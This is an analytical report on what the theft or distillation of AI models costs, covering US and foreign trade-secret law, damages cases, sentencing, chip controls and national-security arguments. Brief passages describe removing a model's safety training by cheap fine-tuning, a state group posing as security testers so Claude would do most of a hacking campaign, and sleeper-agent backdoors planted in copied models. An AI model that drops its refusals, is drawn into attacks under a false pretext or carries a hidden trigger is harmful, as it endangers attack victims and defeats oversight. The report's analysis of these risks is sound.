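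Most of Anthropic's value also depends little on the models it sells today. At a 40% margin, its gross profit in the third quarter would have been $6.8 billion, less than half a percent of the company's $1.5 trillion value. The theft of one model would matter greatly to investors only if it changed what they expected from later models, for instance by convincing them that the company couldn't keep a secret.

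Markets do react when a company seems to be losing its lead. According to Mowshowitz, the value of Anthropic implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% after its third-quarter results. He connects the company's slower growth with a period in which its models compared less well with rivals'. Anthropic was then aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 4% of which is $56 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known about this period.

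A lower share price harms the company itself mainly when it needs to raise money. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of $79.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If a theft just before the sale had lowered the price by 5%, the company would have received about $4 billion less, which is seven times the lost profit in the example. A theft a month later would not have changed the amount raised.

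Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about distillation and stolen weights. Three weeks later, they paid more than the $70 to $78 a share it had first proposed, so they evidently didn't think the known risk made the company a bad investment. They could react quite differently to a confirmed theft.

### When one model is the whole business

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so the company could survive any of the losses in the table. Smaller developers could absorb much less. In the months covered by Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million, about a sixth of what it spent, and Z.ai had $27 million, less than a tenth. Losing half its sales to a copy would have cost MiniMax $26.5 million, about 8% of its spending. Investors were funding most of the spending that revenue didn't cover, so the theft would have been far more dangerous to MiniMax if it had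 made them stop.

A company without such investors depends on its customers. A hypothetical ten-person company sells only a crack detector like the pump firm's, which cost $400,000 to build. Each year it sells $2 million of licences, spends $400,000 on serving customers and $1.2 million on salaries, and makes a profit of $400,000. It has a five-year lead because a competitor would need that long to collect enough pictures of cracked housings.

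Then a copy takes 30% of the company's customers and forces it to cut the price by 20%. Sales fall to $1.12 million and the cost of serving customers to $280,000, but the salaries stay the same. The company now loses $360,000 a year. If it carried on for the full five years, it would be $3.8 million worse off than without the copy. Closing at once would limit the loss to the $2 million in profit it had expected, which is still five times what the detector cost to build. It would also put the ten employees out of work.

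## How courts put a price on a stolen model

The ten-person company could sue whoever copied its crack detector. In the United States, its most likely claim would be theft of a trade secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which has let owners bring such claims in federal court since 2016. A trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret.

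### Why weights are trade secrets

The owner has to tell the court exactly what its secret is. In *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. The TriZetto Grp., Inc* (2023), decided on appeal by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, the software firm TriZetto had listed 104 secrets. Its witness explained what each one was, how the firm had developed it, what it was worth and that the firm kept it confidential. An owner of stolen weights can point to the file, but know-how, such as a habit of running experiments in a certain order, is harder to define.

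Reasonable measures usually include passwords, a short list of people with access, and confidentiality agreements with staff and customers. They needn't be perfect. In a 1970 case about photographers who had flown over DuPont's half-built methanol plant to learn a secret process, a federal appeals court held that DuPont didn't have to put a temporary roof over the site. By that reasoning, a developer at or near SL3 would keep its protection even though a state agency could probably break in. A firm that emailed its weights to customers without having them promise secrecy would probably lose it.

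The law also forbids only improper ways of learning a secret. These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery, according to the statute quoted in *Computer Sciences v. Tata Consultancy* (Higginson, 2025), a ruling from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. A foundry that bought the pump firm's camera and read the model out of its memory may therefore have done nothing wrong, unless it had agreed not to extract the model.

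Copyright is poorly suited to protecting model weights because US law reserves it for works with a human author, and a program calculates the weights. It does cover the training code, which people write. A developer could argue that its engineers are the authors of the weights because they chose the data and method, but this argument is weak because nobody chose the billions of numbers themselves. Patents cover inventions such as a new training method, but the applicant has to publish how the method works and often waits two years or more for a decision, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days. A patent on a training method also might not stop a thief who only runs the finished model.

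Secrecy can end overnight. If an employee posts the weights online and they become widely known, the owner can still sue the employee but will have trouble stopping strangers from using the weights.

### Three measures of damages

Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a court can award the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the thief not already counted in that loss. It can instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly what the thief would have paid for a licence. If the thief acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice the damages as punishment, for a total of up to three times the original sum.

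Suppose a rival copies the model from the previous section, which has a six-month lead. The rival takes 10% of the customers and the owner cuts its price by 5%, so the owner loses $570 million. The rival charges its new customers $80 million a month and spends $60 million a month serving them. It also avoids the cost of training a model. The owner spent $802 million on its final training run, or about $8.4 billion including the rest of the year's research compute.

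| What the court counts | Damages |
|---|---|
| Royalty of 15% on the rival's sales | $72 million |
| The rival's profit | $120 million |
| Royalty of half the cost of the final run | $401 million |
| The owner's lost profit | $570 million |
| Avoided cost, final run only | $802 million |
| Avoided cost, all research compute | $8.4 billion |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. The owner can't add the rival's $120 million to its own $570 million, because the rival earned that money from customers the owner lost. But if $30 million of it came from a country where the owner doesn't do business, a court could add that amount and award $600 million.

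The royalty depends on an imaginary negotiation, but in this case the owner and the rival would never have agreed on a price. The owner wouldn't have sold a licence for $72 million if it expected to lose $570 million, and the rival wouldn't have paid $570 million to earn $120 million.

Avoided cost has a similar weakness. Nobody would spend $802 million on a model to earn $120 million, so without the theft the rival would probably have stayed out of the market. Counting the $802 million as savings makes more sense if the rival also wanted the model for something else, such as its own research.

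Even then, the saving should reflect what the rival would have spent, which may be less than what the owner spent. *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an expert for the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services wanted to reduce the figure by 30 to 40% because labour was cheaper overseas. A model thief could point to the falling cost of training. If that cost halves every eight months, a rival that stole the model a year after the $802 million training run would have saved only $284 million.

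### The dispute over avoided development cost

American courts disagree about when an owner can claim the thief's avoided costs. Syntel, a former subcontractor of TriZetto, had used TriZetto's secrets to upgrade insurance software for a large customer. Syntel made $823,899 in profit from the job, while TriZetto's expert estimated that TriZetto had lost $8.5 million in profit. The expert also calculated that Syntel had avoided $285 million in development costs, out of more than $500 million that TriZetto had spent on the software, and suggested half of the avoided costs as a royalty. The jury awarded the full $285 million plus $570 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to $285 million.

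The Second Circuit threw out the $285 million because it found that the theft had not harmed TriZetto beyond the $8.5 million. TriZetto still had its software, which was worth more than before. Syntel had never built a competing program, and an injunction barred it from using the secrets again. The court thought the award amounted to punishment. But it said a future case might come out differently if the thief had used the secret to develop its own product, had destroyed the secret's value, or could not be stopped from profiting further.

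TriZetto then also lost the royalty. New York law ties damages to the owner's actual loss, and the trial court found no reasonable relation between that loss and the $142 million royalty, as Faegre Drinker's *Under New York Law Trade Secret Damages Must Reflect Plaintiffs Actual Loss* reports. A second trial on damages ended in a $70 million judgment for lost profits, according to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*. That is about eight times the expert's original figure.

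The new figure included a different kind of loss, price erosion, which is the money an owner loses by having to lower its prices. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in 70 Million Trade Secret Verdict* explains that the court accepted this claim. In the invented theft, price erosion accounts for $45 million of the owner's $95 million monthly loss, so an owner that counted only the customers who left would claim only slightly more than half of its loss.

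Other appeals courts have been more willing to award damages for avoided costs. In 2022 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled against a Chinese glassmaker that had obtained a secret report on PPG's aircraft windows. The glassmaker had made no money from the report, but the court upheld damages of $8.8 million for the research costs the company had avoided, an amount the trial court had tripled to $26.4 million.

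In November 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld an award against Tata of $56 million in avoided costs and $112 million in punitive damages. Tata had used Computer Sciences' secrets to win a $2.6 billion contract and develop its own insurance software. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2026, so the federal appeals courts remain split over avoided-cost damages, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026) explains.

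Lawyers disagree about which side the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, is on. Farella counts it among the courts that allow avoided costs, and Faegre Drinker among those that first require some harm to the owner. In 2020 the court upheld a $140 million award against Tata for taking files from Epic Systems, which had suffered no economic harm. In 2024 it wrote in a footnote that it agreed with the Second Circuit. But in that case Hytera had used Motorola's source code to build a competing radio, so Motorola would have won under either rule.

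An owner who recovers avoided costs may be unable to stop the thief from using what it built. 600 Camp's *Injunction, Modified* (2025) reports that the Fifth Circuit would not let Computer Sciences both collect avoided costs and bar Tata from using the technology it had built. The reasoning is that a company that has paid for development should get to keep what it developed. This could be a bad bargain for an AI developer. If a thief had used the stolen model to help train a new one, the owner might receive $802 million and then have to compete with the new model for years.

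Damages for stolen weights therefore depend largely on what the thief did with them. A company that sold access to a copy would have built a competing product, so the owner would have a decent claim to avoided costs even in New York. The owner would have a similar claim against a foreign ministry that ran the copy on its own chips, since no American injunction would stop it, though the money would be hard to collect. An engineer who took the file home and never opened it would probably owe nothing for development costs in New York, but might owe a great deal in Texas.

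No award comes close to the $8.4 billion in the table. The large awards in IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025) include a California judgment against the oil company Phillips 66 for $605 million plus $195 million in punitive damages. The $800 million total is about the price of the hypothetical training run. The same article mentions a medical device company that won $452 million from a jury but ended up with $59.4 million and a permanent injunction.

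### Cases about departing staff

The closest real cases to model theft involve employees who left with files. In Waymo v. Uber, Google's self-driving car company alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. Much of the dispute was about laser sensors. Waymo estimated its damages at about $1.9 billion, but settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, for Uber shares worth about $245 million.

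Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade-secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one, for stealing a document that tracked the project's progress, and accepted that the loss from it was up to $1.5 million. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it. The three sums differ so much partly because Waymo was claiming for the technology, while the plea covered one document.

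AI companies have begun to sue each other over departing staff too. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain source code and methods for running data centres. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the employees had done but said little about OpenAI's own conduct. The judge allowed xAI to revise it. Also in September 2025, Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor over a former employee who had allegedly taken more than 100 documents, many of them about customers. In such cases, the owner has to connect the new employer to the theft before the court considers the price of what was taken.

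### How criminal courts count the loss

In a criminal case, the loss affects how long the thief goes to prison. Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which they don't have to follow. The guidelines add points based on the actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. To estimate the loss from a stolen trade secret, a judge may consider what the information cost to develop or how much value it lost.

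Those two figures can differ widely when the owner still has the model. Under the table in force when a court sentenced Linwei Ding in September 2026, a first offender with no countable loss and no other adjustments faced zero to six months. A loss of $72 million, the smallest figure for the hypothetical theft, raised the range to about eight to ten years. A loss of $802 million raised it to between 15 and 20 years, and a loss of $8.4 billion gave the same range because the table stops at $550 million. The maximum sentence for a single count of trade-secret theft is ten years.

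Prosecutors often argue for development cost as the measure of loss. In one sentencing memo, the Justice Department relied on an Air Force colonel's calculation of what it had cost to write a set of military technical orders. In the case of Yihao Pu, who had taken trade secrets from the investment firm Citadel, prosecutors also stressed the cost of research and calculated a sentencing range of 87 to 108 months (U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of Illinois' *Pu sentencing memo*). The judge sentenced Pu to three years. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit set that sentence aside because nobody had shown that Pu intended to cause Citadel a loss equal to its development costs.

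The same question came up in the case of Ding, the Google insider who uploaded the files to a personal account and founded a company in China before he left. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, the government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets. They covered the systems Google uses to train models, namely its AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include any model's weights.

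Ding was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

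Ding's lawyers then asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't show Ding had intended a financial loss. They also pointed to the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing.

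A year is twice the top of the range his lawyers proposed but far shorter than the sentence Google's development costs would have implied. The case shows that a large development budget counts for little when the thief hasn't used the secret and the owner hasn't lost it, not that courts place a low value on AI secrets.

### Distillation

The companies accused of distilling Claude never had its weights, so Anthropic would need a different legal claim. The simplest is breach of contract, because American developers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Winning damages is harder. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude would have cost $2.0 million to $4.9 million at list price, and Anthropic received whatever its customers paid. It would have to prove how much business it lost because distillation improved MiniMax's model, and nobody outside MiniMax can measure that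 improvement.

Anthropic would also struggle to claim that MiniMax had copied its property. Developers' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in a model's answers, and under US law text without a human author has no copyright.

Trade-secret law might still apply. Studying a product to learn how it works is lawful, but misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a secret, and the accused companies allegedly used false identities. Answers sold to millions of people are hardly secret, but a case about insurance quotes may help developers. Compulife let the public look up quotes one at a time, and a hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect about 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. A developer could make the same argument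 about millions of its model's answers, but a student model contains no copy of the teacher's weights.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the trade-secret question novel and unsettled. It suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may apply more directly because the companies behind the campaigns used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break this law by misusing information they are entitled to access. So a paying customer who trains a model in breach of the terms of service probably doesn't break it, but a company that returns under a false name after a ban might. Even a successful lawsuit would recover little, since the act mostly covers the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion.

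Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that someone who gets a contract by lying can commit fraud even without meaning to cause the other side a financial loss. A distiller who paid full price under a false name could therefore still be guilty. Any defendants in China would be hard to bring to court, as Just Security notes.

Some people want a new law. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS has urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. CNAS counts getting around a provider's contractual controls as unauthorised access, which goes further than the hacking law. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns. A broad ban on distillation could also catch ordinary American developers.

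Many people find it hard to sympathise with the developers, who trained their models on text scraped from the internet without asking its authors. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in that case in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A distiller may argue that training on Claude's answers should be considered fair for the same reason.

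The developers' best reply is that a language model is a different kind of product from a novel, whereas a distilled model directly substitutes for its teacher, and that the distillers lied to get access. The first point is weaker, because many authors and news publishers say that chatbots do compete with them. The second doesn't depend on who owns the answers. In court, the charge of hypocrisy probably wouldn't help a distiller much, because judges normally refuse to help a claimant with "unclean hands" only if the misconduct is connected with the dispute. The charge may matter more in Congress, where developers are asking for new protection.

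### Europe and China

European Union law also protects trade secrets and allows reverse engineering. A court considers both the owner's lost profits and the thief's unfair gains, or sets a lump sum based on what a licence would have cost. The EU's trade-secrets directive doesn't provide for the punitive damages that American courts can award, so a thief would often pay less for the same theft.

Chinese courts base damages on the owner's loss or the thief's gain, and can multiply that amount by up to five if the theft was serious and malicious. If neither can be worked out, the court can award up to five million yuan, or about $700,000. Development cost matters mainly when the theft has made the secret public. Judges may then consider what the research cost and how long the owner's advantage would have lasted. This is close to the Second Circuit's exception for a secret that the thief has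 destroyed.

In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court also ruled on the copying of a model itself. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, used the model to turn people's faces into cartoons, and a rival photo app had used the same structure and parameters. The court treated this as unfair competition, because Douyin had invested heavily in training the model and the rival had taken the result without doing the work.

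## How a country loses when a model is taken

A foreign ministry that ran a stolen model on its own 160 chips would cost the owner about $1.8 million a year in profit, by the earlier estimate. The loss to the owner's country would not appear in the owner's accounts, and it could be far larger or nothing at all, depending on what the ministry did with the model. The ministry might translate documents, plan a disinformation campaign or search a power grid's software for flaws.

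### A capability sooner

A rival that copies a model gains the model's abilities sooner than it would have on its own. In the best-documented military example, CNAS reports that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which runs psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on an AI system that uses a DeepSeek model. China's security services have also adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for mass surveillance.

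Chinese forces use a capable model when they have one, but it is much less clear that theft helped them. DeepSeek built the model itself, and the US agencies accuse it of training partly on American models' answers since late 2024. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much sooner the model was ready because of those answers. If it was three months, then distillation gave Unit 61716 three extra months of use, and the rest of the project would have happened anyway.

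CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on answers from American models, others can distil from that model freely, so the Chinese army need not deal with the company that collected the answers.

### Getting round the limits on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder to train a frontier model there. A country that steals a model's weights can skip the training. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips like the H800. The $802 million training run in the earlier example took 401 million chip-hours, so these chips would need more than four and a half years to repeat it. With stolen weights, they could serve about 62 ministries of the size described earlier as soon as the software worked. There would still be too few of them to serve a mass market, which would take 94,000 chips, or to train a successor in a reasonable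 time.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, describes how a thief can get more output from the same chips by distilling the stolen model into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. If a smaller model uses a tenth as many weights for each token, the same chips can produce roughly ten times as many tokens, though with some loss of quality. Distillation also works better when the thief has the weights, because the thief can then see the stolen model's full reasoning and probabilities.

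Chip controls therefore still limit the value of a stolen model, even though theft weakens them. CNAS makes the same point about distillation, since Chinese developers need computing power to train on the answers they collect and to offer the resulting models to many users.

### Models without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. They also run separate programs that filter questions and answers, and they ban customers who misuse the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters or bans, and can then train it to stop refusing.

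Removing a model's refusals is cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did it to a model whose weights Meta had published, by training a small set of additional weights on examples of a model complying with harmful requests. This took one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. A frontier model is much larger and would need more chips, but the cost would still be tiny compared with that of the original training. The method removes only the refusals, so if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the thief would have to supply it.

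A state with its own weapons laboratories gains less from this than a group without experts. The danger to the owner's country is probably greatest if the copy spreads beyond the state that took it. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, partly because its relations with other countries would suffer if the theft became known. But someone else could steal the copy from that state.

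### Finding weaknesses in an opponent's systems

A model that is good at reading code can find flaws in it and write programs to exploit them. CNAS worries about two Chinese hacking groups in particular. Volt Typhoon gained access to critical US infrastructure for possible later use, and Salt Typhoon broke into major American telecommunications carriers. CNAS expects that a Chinese model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would make such intrusions faster, harder to detect and easier to repeat on a large scale. Neither group needed a stolen model for these intrusions, so the loss from a theft is the additional harm the model would let them do.

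In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing, and Claude did 80 to 90% of it. The attacks succeeded in a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had been running its own copy of the weights, Anthropic would not have seen the activity and could not have stopped the group from using the model.

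The owner's country can use the same model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, which is where a lead is most useful. Suppose a new model finds several flaws, repairs take four months, and a rival needs six months to build an equally good model. The repairs are finished two months before the rival can find the flaws. If the rival steals the model on the first day and has it running a month later, the systems are exposed for three months. In practice, many organisations install repairs late or never, and they would be exposed even without a theft.

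An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it. The Cipher Brief mentions experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models, which seem harmless in tests and later misbehave. It warns that China could do this to models meant for American infrastructure or defence. If an intruder both copied and altered a model, the owner would have a worse model and a better-equipped rival.

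### Unreleased models

The Cipher Brief argues that the most valuable model to steal is one its developer has not yet released. Such a model may be the best in the world, and a few may be specialised in AI research. Developers already use their models for AI research. MiniMax, for example, has said that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal "GPT-8" that makes AI research five times as fast. Suppose OpenAI is 12 months of ordinary research ahead of a rival when it starts using the model. In the next six months it does 30 months' worth of research while the rival does six, so the lead grows to 36 months of ordinary research. If the rival steals the model at the start, it also does 30 months' worth, and the lead stays at 12 months. At its new speed, the rival could do those 12 months of research in less than two and a half months.

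The fivefold figure is only an illustration, and a rival short of chips would gain less from the same model. Researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments that a cleverer model can't speed up. If waiting takes half their time and the model makes the rest of the work five times as fast, research overall goes about 1.7 times as fast. If a shortage of chips raises waiting to 80% of their time, research goes only 1.2 times as fast. Banerjee adds that an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth stealing.

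### Discoveries made with the model

Some of a model's outputs are worth stealing on their own. A mathematical discovery, for example, can fit in an email, and a thief doesn't need chips to use it. This became a practical concern for encryption in late 2026.

Much of the encryption on the internet uses RSA or elliptic curves. Both rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses other problems. Several of these involve lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

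On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers noted that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

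Two days later NSA (2026) urged everyone who runs or supplies America's most sensitive government systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name any company or algorithm.

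The secret discoveries may concern the older methods rather than lattices. NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and told operators to remove several widely used methods, though it did not say that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people in a post to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

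No one has reported that a foreign government obtained these discoveries. The harm from a leak would depend on when it let a rival read a country's messages. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years, and it changes to secure encryption at the end of 2030, the American deadline for protecting the most important systems' key exchange. A rival that records the messages and learns to read them in 2041 gets only those that no longer need to be secret. If a leak lets it read them at the start of 2030, it gets everything it has recorded since the start of 2020, and can read new messages until the ministry changes its encryption at the end of the year. A leak that brought the attack forward from 2050 to 2041 would save the rival nine years of work but would not harm the ministry.

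The NSA is now treating the research itself as something to guard. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, it is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the agency has already halted the laboratories' AI cryptography research, and argues that stopping such work is unwise and won't succeed. The short leads described earlier support the claim that it won't succeed. If other developers' models catch up within months, those developers may make the same discovery without stealing anything. A few months of secrecy could still be useful if people spend them replacing vulnerable systems.

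### The argument from national security

Those who call model theft a threat to national security rely on five premises:

1. One country's models are ahead of its rivals'.
2. The lead makes that country safer.
3. A copy of the model passes the lead to the thief.
4. The thief has the chips to use the copy on the scale it needs.
5. No published model would have served the thief as well.

Many people who work on the subject support this argument. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important item. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations. The ranking also shows only how worried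 these experts are, not what a theft would cost.

American models are ahead by most measures. The comparisons described earlier put the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Private models on either side could make the true lead longer or shorter. A lead in test scores also does not necessarily mean a lead in use.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that China could achieve military and economic superiority, and with it "a strategic monopoly on global power", if it developed advanced artificial general intelligence first, whether by its own work or by espionage. Arnold therefore compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. If AI becomes that powerful within a short time, even a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. If its effects arrive gradually, such a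 lead matters much less, because armed forces often take years to buy new equipment and learn to use it. Hacking is an exception, since a hacker can use a new model as soon as it works.

A lead may also make everybody safer by giving the leader time to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When the teams know how they are doing, the risk of disaster is greatest if they are close together, and theft brings them closer. But the model leaves out most of what governments could do besides building AI faster, such as sabotaging a rival or negotiating with it, so its result is only suggestive.

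Stolen weights give a thief the model's current abilities but little of the know-how used to build it. The thief would soon have to steal again or fall behind again, unless the model was good enough at research to make up for the missing know-how. Distillation gives the thief even less.

How many chips a thief needs depends almost entirely on what the thief wants to do with the model. A few hundred would be enough for an intelligence service, but far too few to raise productivity across an economy or to run the experiments that AI research needs.

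The argument that a country loses when a model is stolen is weakest for models already on sale, because a rival can often use a free model instead. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, which Meta gives away. Unit 61716 used a DeepSeek model. For propaganda and office work, a free model is nearly as good as the best one, and downloading it carries no risk of a diplomatic crisis. For hacking, the best free models are four to seven months behind, so stealing a better one could save a country up to that much time. The argument is stronger for unreleased models, which have no published equivalent.

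When a released model is stolen, the country therefore loses a few months of its lead in a few fields, especially hacking. The loss could be much larger for an unreleased model that speeds up research, depending on the actual speedup and how many chips the thief has. The monopoly on power that Arnold fears would require both a large speedup and many chips.

### What Soviet spies saved

The Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets is the usual historical comparison. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists on the Manhattan Project, each gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting the design from two sources reassured Soviet leaders that it wasn't American disinformation. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American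 test.

The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spies saved the Soviet Union two to three years. Without them, it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, six or seven years after 1945 instead of four. The Soviet test of a more powerful, homegrown design in 1951 gives his estimate some support, although its makers had learned from building the copy. Michael Gordin is more doubtful in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He thinks the stolen data may have saved Soviet scientists no time, because they checked it so laboriously, though it certainly spared them much uncertainty.

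Even two years may have mattered a great deal. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed. Some historians think he agreed partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans from intervening. Others give more weight to the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea.

The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, much as the United States now tries to keep advanced chips out of China. The Soviet Union's ore was poorly suited to a simple uranium bomb but good enough for making plutonium. The stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb, which helped the Soviet Union work around its shortage of high-quality ore.

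In other ways, the comparison understates what a model thief would gain. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing uranium and plutonium. Stolen bomb designs gave the Soviet Union know-how, but it still had to build its own reactors and factories. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, can make as many copies as it likes, and can find out in an afternoon whether it works.

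But a stolen model also loses its value much faster than a stolen bomb design. A model can be out of date within a year, while a bomb built to the 1945 design was still a terrible weapon ten years later. The American government published an outline of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, but no bomb close to the best was freely available. Free models are now less than a year behind the best, so a thief can hardly gain three years by stealing a model that is already on sale. Two to three years is therefore a poor forecast for the theft of a model.

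### Why the loss is measured in time

People who write about model theft and national security usually measure the loss in months or years of lead. Time is easier to estimate than money, because analysts can compare the dates on which different models reached the same score. Safety from attack also has no market price. But the amount of time lost does not fully measure the harm. In the encryption example, losing nine years did the ministry no harm when those years fell after 2041.

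The Cipher Brief quotes an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. That figure is the top of a range that starts at $225 billion and also covers counterfeit goods and pirated software. Because it measures companies' losses across the whole economy, it is of little use for judging the theft of models or the harm to national security.

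A defensible estimate would need to start with how much sooner the rival got the ability than it would have from its own work or a published model. Then it would need the harm that the rival could do in that time:

expected loss = years gained × rise in the yearly chance of harm × damage + cost of responding

Suppose a theft gives a rival better hacking tools four months early. During those months, the yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage to the power grid rises from 1% to 3%. The added expected damage is a third of a year times 2% times $100 billion, or about $667 million. It would be $3.3 billion if the chance rose to 11%, and $67 million if the chance rose only to 1.2%. Nobody can say which of these is closest, because the chance depends on the rival's intentions. Hacking tools are far more dangerous in a crisis over Taiwan than in a quiet year. Other harms, such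 as better propaganda, would have to be estimated separately and added, and for some of them even the damage is hard to put into dollars.

The cost of responding is easier to estimate. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems, except the most sensitive ones, to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. If a leaked discovery forced agencies to hurry and this raised the bill by a fifth, the leak would cost about $1.4 billion, even if no adversary ever read a message. Only the increase would count as a loss, because the government had to replace the encryption anyway.

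## Stolen models and autonomous weapons

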